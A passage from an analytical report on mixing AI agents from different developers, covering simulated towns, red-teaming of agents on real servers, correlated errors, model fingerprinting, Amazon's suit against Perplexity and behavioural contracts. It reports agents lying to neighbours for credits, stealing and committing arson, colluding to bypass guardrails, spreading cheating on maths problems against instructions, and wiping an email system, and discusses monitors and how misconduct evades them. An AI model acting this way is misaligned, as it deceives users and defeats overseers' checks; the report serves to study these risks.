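With these weights, the same-model towns' results predict a violation rate of 3.05%, but the mixed town's rate was 1.49%. The interaction effect, I, is therefore about −1.6 percentage points, so the mixed town had about half the violations expected from its members' self-play results. Grok accounts for four-fifths of the drop. A plausible reason is that Grok agents soon provoke retaliation from other Grok agents but not from Claude agents.

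Emergence AI, the company behind the study, states on its web page about the experiment, *Emergence World*, that Claude agents turned to "intimidation and theft" alongside agents running on other models. It concludes that a safe agent can learn bad habits from its peers. Akkil and colleagues' figures give this conclusion little support. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Three violations are too few to distinguish the influence of peers from odd decisions that might have happened in any setting.

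The web page counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper breaks down 237 violations, and neither explains the difference. On the web page, crime in the mixed town rises steeply and then levels off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but according to the web page, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. Two Gemini agents, Mira and Flora, had committed 216 of the 237 violations. According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, one agent voted to remove itself and its partner after both had turned to arson, and the web page identifies that agent as Mira. The loss of the worst offenders could explain the levelling-off even if the other agents did not change their behaviour.

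The mixed town looks worse on other measures, such as survival. All ten agents survived in the Claude town and in the Gemini town, and none did in the other two single-model towns. If each agent in the mixed town had fared as its model did among copies, the three Gemini and two Claude agents would have survived and the rest would have died, but only three agents survived in total.

Lying also went up in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible lies, then checked each one against the town's records. In the most common confirmed lie, an agent begged its neighbours for credits, saying it had none left, when the ledger showed that it did. Ten Claude agents told 18 confirmed lies in their own town, ten Gemini agents told 5 and ten Grok agents told 4. At those rates, the mixed town's agents would have told about six. They told 12, of which Gemini agents told ten and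 Claude agents none. By this measure, Claude agents were more honest in the mixed town than in their own, which is the reverse of the story on the web page. These counts are rough, because the checks didn't cover every town equally and the Grok town lasted only four days.

All the figures come from one representative run of each town. When Akkil and colleagues repeated the runs, each town's general character stayed the same but the numbers varied. They make no causal claims about the models, and they used cheap models rather than each company's best. Emergence AI also builds agents and the systems that coordinate them, which is another reason for caution. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that the results show a need for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system obeys its rules. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company's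 marketing states the finding about Claude more strongly than the paper does.

A sequel in September 2026 received wide coverage but adds little about mixing models. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven identical worlds, each with different agents, while Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight simulations. The researchers confronted the agents with phishing attacks and false rumours over 16 days. A Bulgarian report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, gives the most relevant detail, which is that each world's language drifted. Copies of GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and abbreviated their messages, while copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash became long-winded and used a lot of jargon. Private habits like these made the Hanabi agents fail with unfamiliar partners. It would be easy to swap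 one agent from each of these two worlds and test whether the agents could still understand each other.

### Agents on real servers

Simulations leave out people, who strongly influence what agents do in real use. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on real cloud servers in February 2026, with email accounts, a chat service and almost unlimited control of their own machines. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, and the team described the failures in case studies. The team did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, since one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

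The study included models from two developers, but the best-known case of agents affecting each other involved models from only one. A researcher told two Kimi agents to reply to each other's every message with a thought and a follow-up question. They did this for about an hour, designing a system for coordinating agents in the process, and then stopped on their own. Another time, one of these agents mistook its own earlier posts for messages from a twin and began publishing its source code to compare itself with the twin. The other agent worked out what had happened but didn't step in.

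Shapira and colleagues designed the hour-long exchange after an earlier incident in which two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation and an alarmed owner shut one of them down. A person later turned out to have been prompting them every few messages. Anyone who had read only the agents' side of the log would have mistaken the conversation for a runaway loop between machines.

It is also unclear how much owners direct their agents on Moltbook, a social network where people can, in principle, let agents built on many models talk to strangers' agents. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many posts agents wrote on their own initiative. One of the Kimi agents, Ash, posted there about wiping its own email system to protect a secret, because its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and publish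 the result. Acquaintances of the team then noticed that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. That agent was reacting to Ash's conduct, but its accusation was wrong, since the person whose password was at stake had asked Ash to delete it. Nobody can tell from the posts alone how much each owner had to do with them, or which models were involved.

### Does mixing help or hurt?

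Combining agents from different developers could help or hurt their work. The agents may make fewer identical mistakes, so that one catches what another misses. They may also misread each other more often, and a stronger agent may take advantage of a weaker one. To test whether mixing helps or hurts, an experiment needs to compare mixed and unmixed groups on the same task.

Many tournaments cannot show how mixing models from different developers affects the outcome. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), each language model bargains against three fixed rivals, so models from different companies never face each other. *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding and bluffing, does mix models. Its main runs consist of 60 tournaments in which six language models meet in various groups of four, and 168 games in which one language model faces three scripted players. But no model plays against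 only copies of itself, so the mixed games have no baseline for comparison. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) mixed Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models in a coordination game, but ran only one to three sessions at each group size, so a single unusual session could change the result.

Other designs are better suited to the question. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has five models haggle over prices, each as buyer and as seller against all five. All 25 pairings, including five of self-play, negotiate over the same 600 products. The results fill every cell of the kind of matrix described earlier, so anyone could compute an interaction effect from them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise includes markets with one system and markets with several, and varies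 whether sellers can see rivals' prices. *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game in which everyone can gain, also has both self-play and mixed tables, but it ranks models at the mixed tables with Elo ratings. These ratings show which models tend to finish ahead, not whether a mixed table as a whole produced more or less than a table of copies of one model, which is what matters for interaction effects.

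The forecasts in this table assume that each model performs the same in a mixed group as it did among its own copies. Where the results allow a comparison, some mixed groups did better than forecast and others did worse.

| Test | Forecast from same-model runs | Mixed group | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency in negotiation with clashing goals, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 79.8% | Better |
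| Punches, thefts and arson in the simulated town | 3.05% of actions | 1.49% of actions | Better |
| Survivors in the simulated town | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Worse |
| Confirmed lies in the simulated town | About 6 | 12 | Worse |

In the earlier results, mixing made no obvious difference when language models played Hanabi, but it led to a misunderstanding in the game with the light. Mixing seems to do the most harm when agents need a shared convention and haven't been told which one to use, as with "deadline" in the laptop order.

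There is little evidence that strong agents exploit weak ones, though the possibility merits more study. In the town simulation, the mixed town had the busiest and most unequal economy. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.59, against 0.48 for Claude's town and 0.51 for Gemini's. Only three agents were left in the mixed town, so on the usual formula the richest held about 90% of the wealth. But an agent could become that rich by either outliving the others or cheating them. Detecting exploitation would require comparing what a weak agent earns against a strong one with what it earns against copies of itself. The agents' combined earnings would not be enough, because they could rise even as the weak agent's share fell.

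### Identical errors

Whether shared mistakes are a problem depends on how the agents' work fits together, and a little probability makes this clear. Suppose each of two agents gets a case wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail on the same cases. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If one agent checks the other's work, an error gets through only when both are wrong. When each agent's error rate p is 5%, that happens in 0.25% of cases if the errors are independent, 2.6% if their correlation ρ is 0.5, and 5% if ρ is 1, in which case the checker catches no errors. Other tasks need both agents to be right, as when one negotiates a purchase and the other arranges delivery. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 2p − P(both wrong), which is 9.75% for independent errors but only 5% for identical ones.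 Copies of the same model do better here because their mistakes fall on the same orders. Using a second developer's model therefore makes sense for an auditor but may not for a partner, even without considering misunderstandings between the agents.

Copies of one model can behave alike. Besides the 18 agents that chose the same name for a branch of code, Anthropic describes a writers' workshop in which several agents, given no subject, gave their first stories the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, all the agents chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined everyone's score.

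The most serious example involved a queue for a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's program would only have been wasteful if the others had waited their turn. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. However, it did not test the queue with other companies' models, and any model might write the same kind of program when competing for a slot.

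The simulated towns illustrate the same danger on a larger scale. In towns where every agent ran on the same model, either all ten agents survived or none did. The GPT-5-mini town recorded only two crimes, but its agents failed to do what was needed to stay alive, and all of them died within a week. Mixing models in every town might not have raised the average number of survivors, but it would have made losing a whole town less likely. An insurer or a regulator would care about that even if a typical customer didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because agents in a town also depend on one another and could all die together even if they ran on different models.

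Copies of the same model don't always behave alike, either. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of software, the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Copies of Mythos Preview with the forum found 266 flaws, while independent copies that each searched an assigned area found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort. Both groups found only 12 of the same flaws. About half of the forum group's flaws were outside the areas the independent agents had searched. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. So communication led identical agents to search different places, but it didn't make them better at finding a given flaw.

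In a Google DeepMind experiment, copies of the same model openly disagreed with each other. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions that forbade cheating. Some found a way to cheat, and the practice suddenly spread through the group. Others tried to stop the cheating but lacked the tools to do it. Although all the agents had the same model and the same warning, differences in what they had seen so far were enough to divide them.

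Anderson argues that a monitor, a model that watches other agents for misconduct, should always be a different model from the one it watches, and ideally come from a different family. He distinguishes two ways for bad behaviour to spread. Agents can pass it to each other in messages, which a study he cites found fairly easy to prevent at present, although hidden associations in ordinary text would be much harder to filter. Many agents can also encounter the same feature of a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company's code, and all react badly to it without communicating. Blocking messages doesn't prevent this, and a monitor running on the same model may react just as badly.

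Models from different families may still make correlated errors, since AI companies train them on much of the same public text. None of these studies measured ρ between two developers' models on a task where one checks the other. Within one company, an engineer can choose a monitor from another family and try it, but a shop that wants an independent check on a customer's agent first has to know which model the agent runs on.

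## Finding out which model and developer stand behind an agent

In the laptop sale, the shop might want to know who the agent's principal is, who deployed it, which model it runs on, and which version of that model. The principal owes the $560. The deployer can correct a bad instruction or explain what the agent did. If the shop knows the model, it can look up how well that model works with the shop's own agent, or choose a checker from a different model family. If it also knows the version, it can judge whether last month's tests still apply. A model's name usually identifies its developer, although anyone can download an open model, retrain it and rename it.

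The simplest method is to ask the agent, but the answers are unreliable. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models to name themselves, ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers gave the exact model, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini every time. A model can't find its name by inspecting its own weights, so it gives whatever name its training or instructions make likely.

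### IDs, signatures and attestation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. Anyone about to deal with that instance could look up the information attached to its ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests including certificates or a system card, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. An ID could provide answers to all four questions, but they would be accurate only if whoever filled it in was truthful. Someone could also copy an ID onto another agent, unless using it requires a secret key. A shop whose website is open to people and ordinary software can't easily turn away visitors without an ID, because most visitors don't have one.

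Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the app firm keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. Its software signs each request the agent sends, and the signature covers the shop's domain name, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. Including the domain and expiry time stops an eavesdropper from reusing the signature at another shop or after it expires.

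A valid signature proves that somebody with the app firm's key recently signed a request to this shop. It doesn't show who the shopper is, which model generated the message or whether the app firm is honest. It may not cover the content of the message either, because the sender can leave that part unsigned.

Hardware attestation can identify the model. A chip isolates a program from the machine's operator, computes a hash of the software it has loaded, and signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker has certified. If the hash covers the weights, the shop can compare it with one that developer A has published and learn the exact version without relying on the app firm's word. Attestation doesn't show who the principal is or how the model will behave, and it doesn't cover instructions that someone adds later. It can prove that the attested model wrote a particular message only if the isolated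 program signs its messages with its own key.

Without attestation, even an honest deployer can vouch for the wrong model, because it normally has to rely on what its supplier says. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" produced outputs that were statistically distinguishable from those of the official models on two sets of exam questions. An app firm that rented from this reseller might unknowingly sign a false model name.

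### Fingerprinting a model

Behavioural fingerprinting infers the model from its responses. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) puts eight questions to an application and passes the answers to a trained classifier, which picks the right model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time. A good question gets different answers from different versions but similar answers from the same version, whatever instructions the application has added. For example, asking when a model was last updated works well because models often make up the answer, and what they make up differs between versions.

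Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether a service produces the same range of outputs as a reference copy of the model. In their main experiments, each of the two continues 25 snippets of Wikipedia text about ten times, which gives some 250 outputs apiece. The similarity k of two continuations of the same snippet is the number of positions where they have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. The test then computes

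D = (mean k within the reference) + (mean k within the service) − 2 × (mean k between the two)

If the same model produced both groups, outputs from different groups are about as similar as outputs from the same group, and D is close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the outputs between the groups many times and recalculate D each time.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected changes such as compressing or watermarking a model 77.4% of the time (the median across changes). It almost always detected a swap for a different model, except between some close relatives. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. False alarms would explain only one or two of these. The result doesn't show what a company changed,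 though, and some users may be happy with a cheaper, compressed copy.

### Fingerprinting an agent

Both methods assume that a tester can send any question to the model and read its reply directly, but an agent's scaffold can alter both the question and the reply. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on coding agents that ran on 24 different models in three scaffolds. LLMmap identified the right model 45–57% of the time, depending on the scaffold, and an adapted version of Model Equality Testing did so 67–81% of the time. Their own method, LIDAR, reached 91–99% by recording how the agents worked, such as whether they checked a fix and what they did when a test contradicted their instructions.

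Hidden instructions can also make an honest provider look dishonest. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a provider's own system prompt can distort a model's text so much that a text-based test wrongly indicates that the provider swapped the model. AgentProv therefore compares which tools the model calls.

LIDAR requires the tester to run the scaffold, so it would suit an app firm that wants to check its supplier. The shop sees only what the agent does on its website. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and pauses of 14 models as they browsed Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, and trained a classifier to identify the model from this behaviour. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 96% for the most recognisable model and 45% for the least, against about 7% for random guessing. But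 the classifier did little better than chance on a scaffold it had not been trained on. Training it on both scaffolds raised its average score to between 74% and 81%, so a shop would need examples from every scaffold its customers commonly use.

A shop can do better by asking questions. CAPTA, the method that Yan and colleagues developed, replaces the usual "prove you are human" puzzle with multiple-choice questions about preferences. When they asked models 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red. The shop records in advance how often each model m picks each option. It then names the model with the highest score:

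score(m) = sum over the answers of log P(answer | m)

A ten-question test identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials. Most versions within a family were easy to tell apart, but the test misidentified Grok 4.5 as Grok 4.6 in 6% of trials. In four real agent products running seven models, accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1% with ten answers, possibly because OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted.

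An agent's behavior can reveal its scaffold as well as its model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy servers for hacking agents that release passwords only after the agent has, for example, written a record of the change it wants to make. From the names the agents gave and their writing style, the team picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. It picked the right scaffold out of four 92% of the time, using signs such as how long an agent waited for a slow reply. When the team told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

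These tests identify one model per agent, but an agent can send easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. LIDAR's developers leave this case to future work. The shop's quiz would identify whichever model answered it, which may not be the one that haggled over the price. A deployer who wanted to hide its model could have another model answer every quiz. Retraining also makes a model harder to trace. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 derived models to their parents, LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only 5.

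The table shows which of the four questions each method can answer.

| Method | Principal | Deployer | Model | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | If the issuer includes it | If the issuer includes it | On the issuer's word | On the issuer's word |
| Signed web request | No | Yes | No | No |
| AP2 mandate | Shows the buyer's approval, not necessarily a name | No | No | No |
| Hardware attestation | No | No | Yes, if the hash covers the weights | Yes, if the hash covers the weights |
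| Fingerprinting | No | No | Probably | Often, but less reliably for close relatives |
| Model Equality Testing | No | No | Only whether it matches a reference | Only whether it matches a reference |

### How far to trust a match

Suppose the shop wants to flag agents that run on one particular model, because its own agent often misunderstands that model. The test detects the model 95% of the time and gives a false alarm for 1% of other agents. The model is behind 2% of the agents that visit. Of 10,000 agents, 200 run on the model and the test flags 190 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 9,800. The chance that a flagged agent really runs on the model is therefore

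190 / (190 + 98) ≈ 66%

Only about 66% of the test's flags are correct. If the model were behind 40% of agents, 98% would be. Experiments that give every model an equal share of the trials therefore make identification of rare models look more reliable than it would be in a real shop. A second positive test would raise the 66% to over 99% if its errors were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be, since a scaffold that makes one model look like another may well cause the same error in both tests.

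A model missing from the shop's records makes this worse. A classifier that must choose among 25 known models will label a 26th as one of them. Suppose 300 of the 9,800 other agents run on a new model, and the test wrongly identifies them as the target half the time. False alarms then rise from 98 to 245, and only 44% of flags are correct.

The usual remedy is to let the test return "unknown". When Yan and colleagues removed 5 of their 25 models from the records, CAPTA rejected 89.9% of visits from the missing models and still identified 94.7% of visits from the rest. LIDAR wrongly accepted 12–15% of unknown models and correctly identified only 71–76% of known ones. Recognising unknown models from clicks alone is harder. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models for Lugoloobi and colleagues to identify when their classifier had been trained on it. When they left it out of the training data,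 the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as new on three of the four sets of tasks. Developers release models so often that every shop would regularly get visits from unknown ones.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity raises the question of whether an agent has to identify itself at all. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, citing strong evidence that Perplexity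 had broken a computer-fraud law.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users (the principals) had "accessed" Amazon's platform, not Perplexity (the deployer), which Amazon had complained about, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

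Amazon has amended its complaint and claims that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim could matter because the appeals court's reasoning depended on users doing the accessing. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger (2026), dated 1 December) reports that the judge has trimmed the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

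The appeals court's ruling concerns permission to enter a computer, so it doesn't settle whether an agent must identify itself. Amazon has a reasonable argument that it should. Comet's agent enters private customer accounts, and a shop that can't tell an agent from its customer will struggle to investigate when an order goes wrong. But once Amazon can recognise an agent, it can block it, as it did with Meta's Muse in September. Perplexity says Amazon's real objection is that agents don't look at its advertising. If shops shut out agents that identify themselves, deployers have a good reason to disguise theirs. A fairer rule would require deployers to sign their agents' requests and limit a large shop's grounds for refusing those agents. Neither part would require Amazon to know which model an agent runs on.

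### Privacy and unequal treatment

The shop can hold someone accountable without learning who the shopper is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one organisation's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The app firm could give its agent a different ID at each shop and keep a private list linking the IDs to customers. If an order went wrong, the shop would give the app firm the ID, and the firm would contact the shopper. Two shops could not tell from the IDs that they had served the same person, but they could still tell from her delivery address.

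The app firm would then hold a record of where each customer shops, and customers may not trust it with that. In November 2026, two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it collected the addresses of the websites they visited even after they switched the collection off. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, one had used Comet for banking and both had researched medical conditions. The allegations remain unproven.

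Revealing the model creates a different risk, because a seller can use the information against the buyer. LLMmap points out that an attacker who knows the model can practise on another copy of it before attacking the target. Yan and colleagues warn that a shopping site could show agents fake promotions that human visitors never see. An ordinary shop could also bargain harder. If it knew that developer A's model usually agrees to $580, it would have little reason to accept $560.

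Secrecy offers buyers little protection, though. A CAPTA quiz of 10 to 30 questions adds at most about 14 cents to the cost of running the agent, and the agent's side pays it. Random pauses between clicks made Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier less accurate only until they retrained it on delayed clicks. Withholding the model's name therefore hinders a shop that wants an independent checker more than it hinders a shop that wants to cheat. A marketplace could instead have deployers disclose the model and version to its operator, and forbid sellers to vary their terms by model. It could enforce this ban by having test buyers make the same request through different models and comparing the offers.

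## Behavioural contracts between agents

A shop that knows which model a customer's agent runs on still has no commitment about what the agent will do, so the two companies could also exchange promises about how their agents will behave. Most of these promises need conditions. For example, a shop can promise that its agent will answer every offer within a minute, but not if the other agent sends a million offers at once. An assume-guarantee contract states both the promise and its conditions.

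### Assumptions and guarantees

The method comes from program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. Two programs that run at the same time can interfere with each other in more ways than anyone can check one by one. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy addressed this problem in 1981 for programs that exchange messages, and Cliff Jones did so in 1983 for programs that share memory. In both methods, you prove each program correct on its own, assuming the other will meet a written condition on its behaviour, and then check that it does.

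Engineers later used the same idea to design whole systems, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general theory. The appeal of contracts is clearest when one company assembles parts from many others. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes suppliers who design their subsystems separately and can still count on them working together.

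A contract is a pair (A, G). Call a complete record of what both sides do a history. The assumption A is the set of histories in which the agent's surroundings behave as required. The guarantee G is the set of histories in which the agent does what it promised. If M is the set of histories the agent can produce, the agent meets the contract when

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also belongs to the set on the right, ∪ means "or", and ¬A stands for the histories in which the assumption fails. So in every history, either the agent keeps its promise or the assumption has failed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this definition to language-model agents. In its example, the agent guarantees to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, and assumes that a separate service gives it valid information about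 that limit.

When two agents with contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) work together, the contract for the pair is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Here ∩ means "and". Before applying the rule, you must widen each guarantee to G ∪ ¬A, so that it explicitly includes the histories in which its assumption fails. The first line means that the pair promises everything that either agent promises. The second means that the outside world must satisfy both assumptions, except in histories where one of the promises is already broken.

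One agent's guarantee can therefore satisfy the other's assumption. Suppose the shopper's agent assumes that prices are in US dollars, and the shop's agent guarantees to quote in US dollars. The pair then needs no guarantee about currency from anyone else, because the assumption fails only if the shop's agent has broken its guarantee.

### Two pricing bots

Suppose two shops list the same refurbished laptop at $600, and each uses a bot to adjust its price. Bot 1 guarantees that when the rival's price moves by some amount, it will move its own price by at most u times that amount. It assumes that the rival's price stays between $300 and $900. Bot 2 makes the same guarantee with a factor of v.

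Let u be 0.9 and v be 0.8. Shop 1's costs rise, and it raises its price once by $50. Bot 2 may respond with a rise of at most $40, bot 1 with at most $36, and bot 2 with at most $28.80. If the first change is d dollars, then n rounds later the change is at most

(uv)ⁿ × d

With uv = 0.72, the tenth round moves the price by less than $2. The movements add up to at most d/(1 − uv), or about $179, for shop 1 and v times that, or about $143, for shop 2. So neither price can leave the range the other bot assumes.

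Stability depends on the product of the two factors, so one bot may overreact if the other is cautious enough. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the changes still die out, but so slowly that they could add up to $1,250. That would take the prices far outside the assumed range, and the contracts would no longer guarantee anything. The product must therefore be far enough below 1 for the assumptions to hold throughout. The Amazon booksellers' rules had a product of about 1.27, so they would have failed this test before either seller started using them.

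Both shops can keep their code private. Each can test its bot on any series of rival prices between $300 and $900, find the largest response, and disclose only the factor and the range. The check then takes one multiplication. The rival still has to trust the disclosed factor, because even if it compares the factor with published prices, it can't easily tell a forbidden response from a price change the shop made for its own reasons.

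With more than two sellers, each bot's response to any one seller must be limited more tightly. Suppose each of n bots may respond to every other seller by a factor of u, and its responses add up. If all the sellers raise their prices by $1, each bot may then add (n − 1)u dollars, so stability requires (n − 1)u to be less than 1. A factor of 0.9 is safe with two sellers, but with three it lets a $1 rise become $1.80 in the next round. To set one limit for every bot, a marketplace has to know how many bots track each other's prices, or limit each bot's total response.

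### Promises that depend on each other

Bot 1's promise holds only while bot 2's price stays in range, and bot 2's promise depends on bot 1's price in the same way. Because the promises are circular, they don't guarantee that either bot will behave, and it would be easy to miss this in a careless proof. If both bots jump to $5,000, each one's assumption has failed, so neither has broken its contract.

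The solution is to order the promises in time. Bot 1 promises to limit its response in round t if bot 2's price was in range up to round t − 1, and bot 2 makes the same promise about bot 1's price. Both prices start at $600, so both promises apply in the first round. Both bots keep them, so the promises also apply in the second round, and so on. Each guarantee has to last one step longer than the assumption behind it, a requirement that Misra and Chandy built into their original method.

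*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular promises for groups of agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent must meet its own obligations and may rely on all the others to meet theirs. The obligations are all safety properties, so any breach happens at a definite moment. Without this restriction, a buyer could promise to pay eventually once the shop has shipped, the shop could promise to ship eventually once the buyer has paid, and both could wait forever without breaking their promises at any particular time. To prevent this, one side has to go first and the other needs a deadline.

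Ordered promises would suit the cable crisis described earlier, in which two nations' AI systems each gain most if both wait for their governments. Each system could promise to wait in any given second if the other waited in the previous one. A system that expects the other to keep this promise has no reason to break its own.

### Promises that hold most of the time

A developer can rarely prove what a language model will do, so its guarantee is usually a rate measured in tests. Suppose each of two agents keeps its promise with probability 0.99 in every exchange, and all the failures are independent. Fifty exchanges involve 100 promises, so the chance that the agents get through them without a breach is

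0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 99% chance of success, each agent would have to meet its contract about 99.99% of the time. By the 3/n rule used earlier, a company would need about 30,000 test exchanges without a failure to show that its agent is this reliable.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, uses the same arithmetic for 100 steps by one agent, and shows how much it helps to repair mistakes. If q is the chance of keeping the promise at each step, r the chance of repairing a breach in time and T the number of steps, then the chance that no breach goes unrepaired is at least

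1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, that is 95%. A shop's agent can apologise for a rude message or correct a wrong price, but it can't repair a breach that reveals a customer's address.

The 37% figure depends heavily on the failures being independent. If no two of the 100 possible failures ever occur in the same run, every run of 50 exchanges has exactly one breach, and the chance of a clean run is zero. If the failures always occur together, 99% of runs are clean. Each agent's own success rate is the same in both cases, so testing the agents separately can't distinguish between the two cases.

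*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether agents fail independently. In 18,000 retail and financial tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had broken its contract. The first agent always ran on Mistral's mistral-small-24b.

| Second agent's model | Both fail, if failures were independent | Both fail, as measured | Both fail, out of tasks where at least one does |
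|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90% |
| A smaller Mistral model | 19.9% | 38.2% | 74% |
| Google's gemma-3-12b | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79% |

Replacing the second copy with a different model made failures less closely linked, but choosing one from another company gave no reliable further benefit. The smaller Mistral model's 74% looks better than Google's 79% mainly because the smaller model often fails alone. The correlation between two agents' errors (ρ), which mattered earlier for checking work, was 0.92 for two copies and 0.82 across the two companies.

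A poor handoff can cause some of these joint failures, because the second agent works from the first one's output. But the team found the same pattern in secondary tests where the agents never saw each other's output. The models were small and broke their contracts in nearly 40% of tasks or more. When the stronger Grok 4.5 went first, it failed in only 1.7% of tasks, and both agents failed in 29% of the tasks where at least one did. The results give good reason to doubt that agents fail independently, but they don't provide a value of ρ for today's best models.

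When both agents have to succeed, it helps if they tend to fail on the same tasks. Two copies of the Mistral model both succeeded in 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate a minimum success rate that doesn't assume independence. For four copies of one model, results for single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding results for groups of three raised the minimum to 41.2%. They observed a rate of 53.3%. Someone has to run the agents together to get the pair and group results, so contracts with statistical promises can't replace joint tests, although they can spare companies from showing each other their code. The certificate also stops being valid when a model's version changes.

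### Checking promises while agents run

Ordinary code can enforce some promises, so they don't have to be statistical. Suppose a language model suggests each new price for shop 1. Before the price goes live, a few lines of code can compare it with the rival's last move and reduce the change if it exceeds the factor u. The limit then holds whatever the model suggests, unless the code has a bug. This works for any promise that a program can check from the agent's messages and actions before they take effect.

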